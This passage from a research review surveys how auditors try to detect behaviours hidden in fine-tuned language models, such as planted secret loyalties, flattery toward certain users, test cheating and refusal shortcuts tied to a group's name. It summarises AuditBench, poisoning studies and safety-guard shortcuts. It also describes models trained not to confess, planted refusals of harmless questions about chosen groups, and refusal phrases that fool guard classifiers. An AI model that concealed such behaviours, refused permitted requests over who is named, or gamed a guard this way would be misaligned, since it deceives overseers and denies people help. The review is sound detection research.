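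On the Gemma model, both methods missed the assumption about gender. They instead reported real side effects of the training: the model's replies had become shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive or unfinished. Kempf and colleagues found that the model never stated its assumption in any of the replies, and that only a few of the prompts could have drawn it out. A similar audit of a safety fine-tune might correctly report that the model refuses more often without revealing that a group's name triggers the extra refusals.

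The fine-tuned Gemma's activations contained evidence of its assumption about the user's gender. Cywiński and colleagues gave a small auditor model either descriptions of active SAE features or the output of a logit lens, which converts a middle-layer activation into scores for words. When the fine-tuned Gemma denied knowing the user's gender, both helped the auditor guess it. On ordinary questions, the same kinds of information from the original Gemma did not help.

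However, the auditor already knew that the secret was the user's gender and only had to choose between male and female. The experiment shows that these tools can help confirm a suspicion, but it didn't test whether an auditor could use them to find a secret they didn't already suspect. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and lets the model continue. This worked more than 90% of the time, better than the other tools, and required no access to activations.

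### Tools that need the right prompt

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia. The researchers planted the behaviours with either example conversations or synthetic documents, then used a weaker or a stronger form of training to teach the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run.

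With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With each of the three best tools, it succeeded in 51.6% to 58.0%. These tools did not read or alter activations, but used a second model to write many varied openings for the model with the planted change to continue. The five tools that read or altered activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models with the stronger training.

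One of the 14 behaviours depends on who the user is. The model gives researchers at Anthropic only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. None of the activation tools helped the agent find this. A tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation did reveal it, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This happened in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

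The activation tools probably failed because most of them read activations from 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts mentions Anthropic, nothing in them would lead the model to represent the favoured users. A shortcut that depends on a group's name would be just as hard to find with prompts that name no groups. The benchmark also applied the tools only to the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't test how much comparing that model with the original would have helped.

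Some failures had more to do with the agent than with the evidence it received. In a model that cheats on programming tests, SAE features pointed to the formats used in competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, SAE features about regulation raised the detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. The agent, Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when it came out, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to make better use of such evidence.

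### Changes that nobody planted

Fine-tuning can also weaken or strengthen safety by accident. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studies 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had published. The researchers compared each version's compliance with the original model's on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. They then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, that makes a fine-tuned model report whether it has become safer, riskier or neither. Their improved adapter processes the original model's output and the change from fine-tuning separately.

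The hardest test used new models and new categories of harm. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model without an adapter | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Always giving the commonest training label | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Probe on the activations | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Standard adapter | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| Improved adapter | 56.3 | 51.9 |

Models without an adapter did worse at describing their own changes than random guessing among the three answers. The improved adapter did clearly better than always giving the same answer on Qwen, but barely better on Gemma. On a score that weights the three answers equally, it got 26.3 on Gemma, while random guessing got 31.3. Unlike a probe, the adapters can also write a report of a few hundred words. The improved adapter's reports were consistently better than the standard adapter's.

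All the test requests are harmful, so a model that refuses more of them counts as safer. If the model had begun to refuse every request that names a group, including harmless ones, this measure would show the improvement but miss the unnecessary refusals. The category for hate and discrimination also doesn't distinguish between groups.

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, asks a narrower question, whether someone has removed or altered a model's safety training. The method uses 16 pairs of similar prompts for each of three concepts. One pair asks how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. It computes a difference of means, projects the activations onto that direction, and measures how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie:

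separation = (average harmful projection − average harmless projection) / standard deviation

The method classifies a model's safety training as intact if the separation is above 3.5. When Messenger set the threshold for each model using the other 13, the method classified 10 of the 14 correctly. Half of the 14 were ordinary instruction-tuned models, so flipping a coin would get about seven right on average, and ten or more right about 9% of the time.

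One of the failures was an "uncensored" Llama model that complied with 97% of harmful requests, even though its separation was 5.45 and its direction had hardly moved. This looks like a readout change like the one Cao and colleagues found after ordinary fine-tuning, and a method that checks only whether the model still encodes harm will miss it.

When the method raises an alarm, it shows that something about the safety training is different, but not which concept changed. Low separation could mean that someone removed refusals from the training data or that the model never had much safety training. Messenger also excludes bias from the method's scope.

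The success rates in these studies measure different things, so they can't be ranked against one another:

| Method | Access needed | What the researchers planted | Success | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference lens (Minder and colleagues) | Activations of both models | False facts, bad advice, secret words or a preference, in 33 models | Broad subject in 91% | 39% with conversation only |
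| *Delta-Crosscoder* | Activations of both models | The same kinds of behaviour, in 10 models | Features that change the behaviour in all 10 | Activation difference lens about equal |
| Diff Mining (Kocher and colleagues) | Next-token scores of both models | 52 beliefs in one model | Related words for at least a third | None given |
| SAE description of replies (Kempf and colleagues) | Replies of both models | Risky advice in one model, an assumed female user in another | 1 of 2 | Language-model baseline also 1 of 2 |
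| Activation tools (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Activations of the tuned model | 14 behaviours in 56 models | 46.9% on the most favourable group | 40.2% with conversation only |
| Self-report with the improved adapter (Yoshida and colleagues) | Weights of both models | Nothing (side effects of 213 fine-tunes) | 56.3% on Qwen, 51.9% on Gemma | 48.4% and 51.0% for a constant answer |
| Separation of harmful and harmless prompts (Messenger) | Activations, plus the original model for some checks | Nothing (safety training altered by others) | 10 of 14 models | About 7 of 14 by chance |

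### Has anyone planted a demographic shortcut?

No one appears to have published a study that planted a demographic or wording shortcut in a safety fine-tune and then tested whether model diffing could find it. The closest demographic example comes from computer security. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) showed that an attacker can tamper with training data to make a model refuse harmless questions about a chosen group while it answers the same questions about others. A medical chatbot built on one such model refused 23% of questions from South Asian patients and very few from anyone else.

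Researchers tested a detector that classifies prompts by the model's activations. Its reported accuracy was at least 98% on other kinds of tampering but only 5% to 13% on planted refusals. The accompanying F1 scores suggest that the lower figures are the share of refused prompts that the detector flagged, which would mean it missed about nine in ten. If they were accuracies on an even mix of prompts, reversing the detector's answers would make it right 87% to 95% of the time.

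The test is weaker evidence about demographic refusals than it seems. The detector was trained on a model that refused questions about men, and Al Mamun and colleagues tested it on one that refused questions about the Democratic Party. The detector failed to transfer between subjects, but the activations may still have contained a sign of the refusal. In a separate analysis, Al Mamun and colleagues report that the tampering created a new refusal direction for the chosen subject. A comparison with the original model might well detect that direction, but neither this detector nor a second one, which inspects the added weights, makes such a comparison.

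A planted refusal of this kind is also deliberate, unlike the shortcut in the example of the 1,000 prompts. Researchers have found an accidental shortcut based on wording, but in a different type of model. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied safety guards, which read a prompt and a reply and decide whether the reply is harmful. In two widely used training datasets, replies to harmful prompts that contained a refusal phrase were almost always labeled "unharmful". Guards trained on this data learned to rely on such phrases, so inserting one into a harmful reply could change the verdict to harmless. Khorramrouz and Levy took their templates from one of these datasets, WildGuardMix.

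Feng and colleagues found the same weakness in released guards whose training data is secret. They could suppress most of it without much damage to the guards' recognition of real refusals, which suggests that the two are at least partly separate in the model. This is good evidence that lopsided safety data produces shortcuts in practice. But the researchers found the imbalance by examining the data, so the study doesn't show that someone could have found the shortcut from the model alone.

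*Refuse without Refusal* comes closest to a controlled experiment on wording in a chat model. It keeps the requests and the reasons for refusing them the same and varies only the form of the refusal. This can show whether stock phrases cause over-refusal, but the experiment was not designed to measure how well a detection method works.

Such a test would be fairly easy to construct. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a base model on the same number of refusals and answers, mixed into the same ordinary instruction data. In the first copy's safety data, 90% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones would name a group. In the second copy's, half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones would. The researchers would first confirm from the models' behaviour that only the first copy had learned the shortcut of refusing prompts that name a group. They would then ask auditors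 who don't know which copy is which to find the shortcut.

The second copy matters because it would reveal false alarms. In the main tests of the activation difference lens, Diff Mining and the AuditBench tools, every fine-tuned model had something planted in it. An agent that always reported a hidden behaviour could have misidentified the behaviour, but it would always have been right that one existed.
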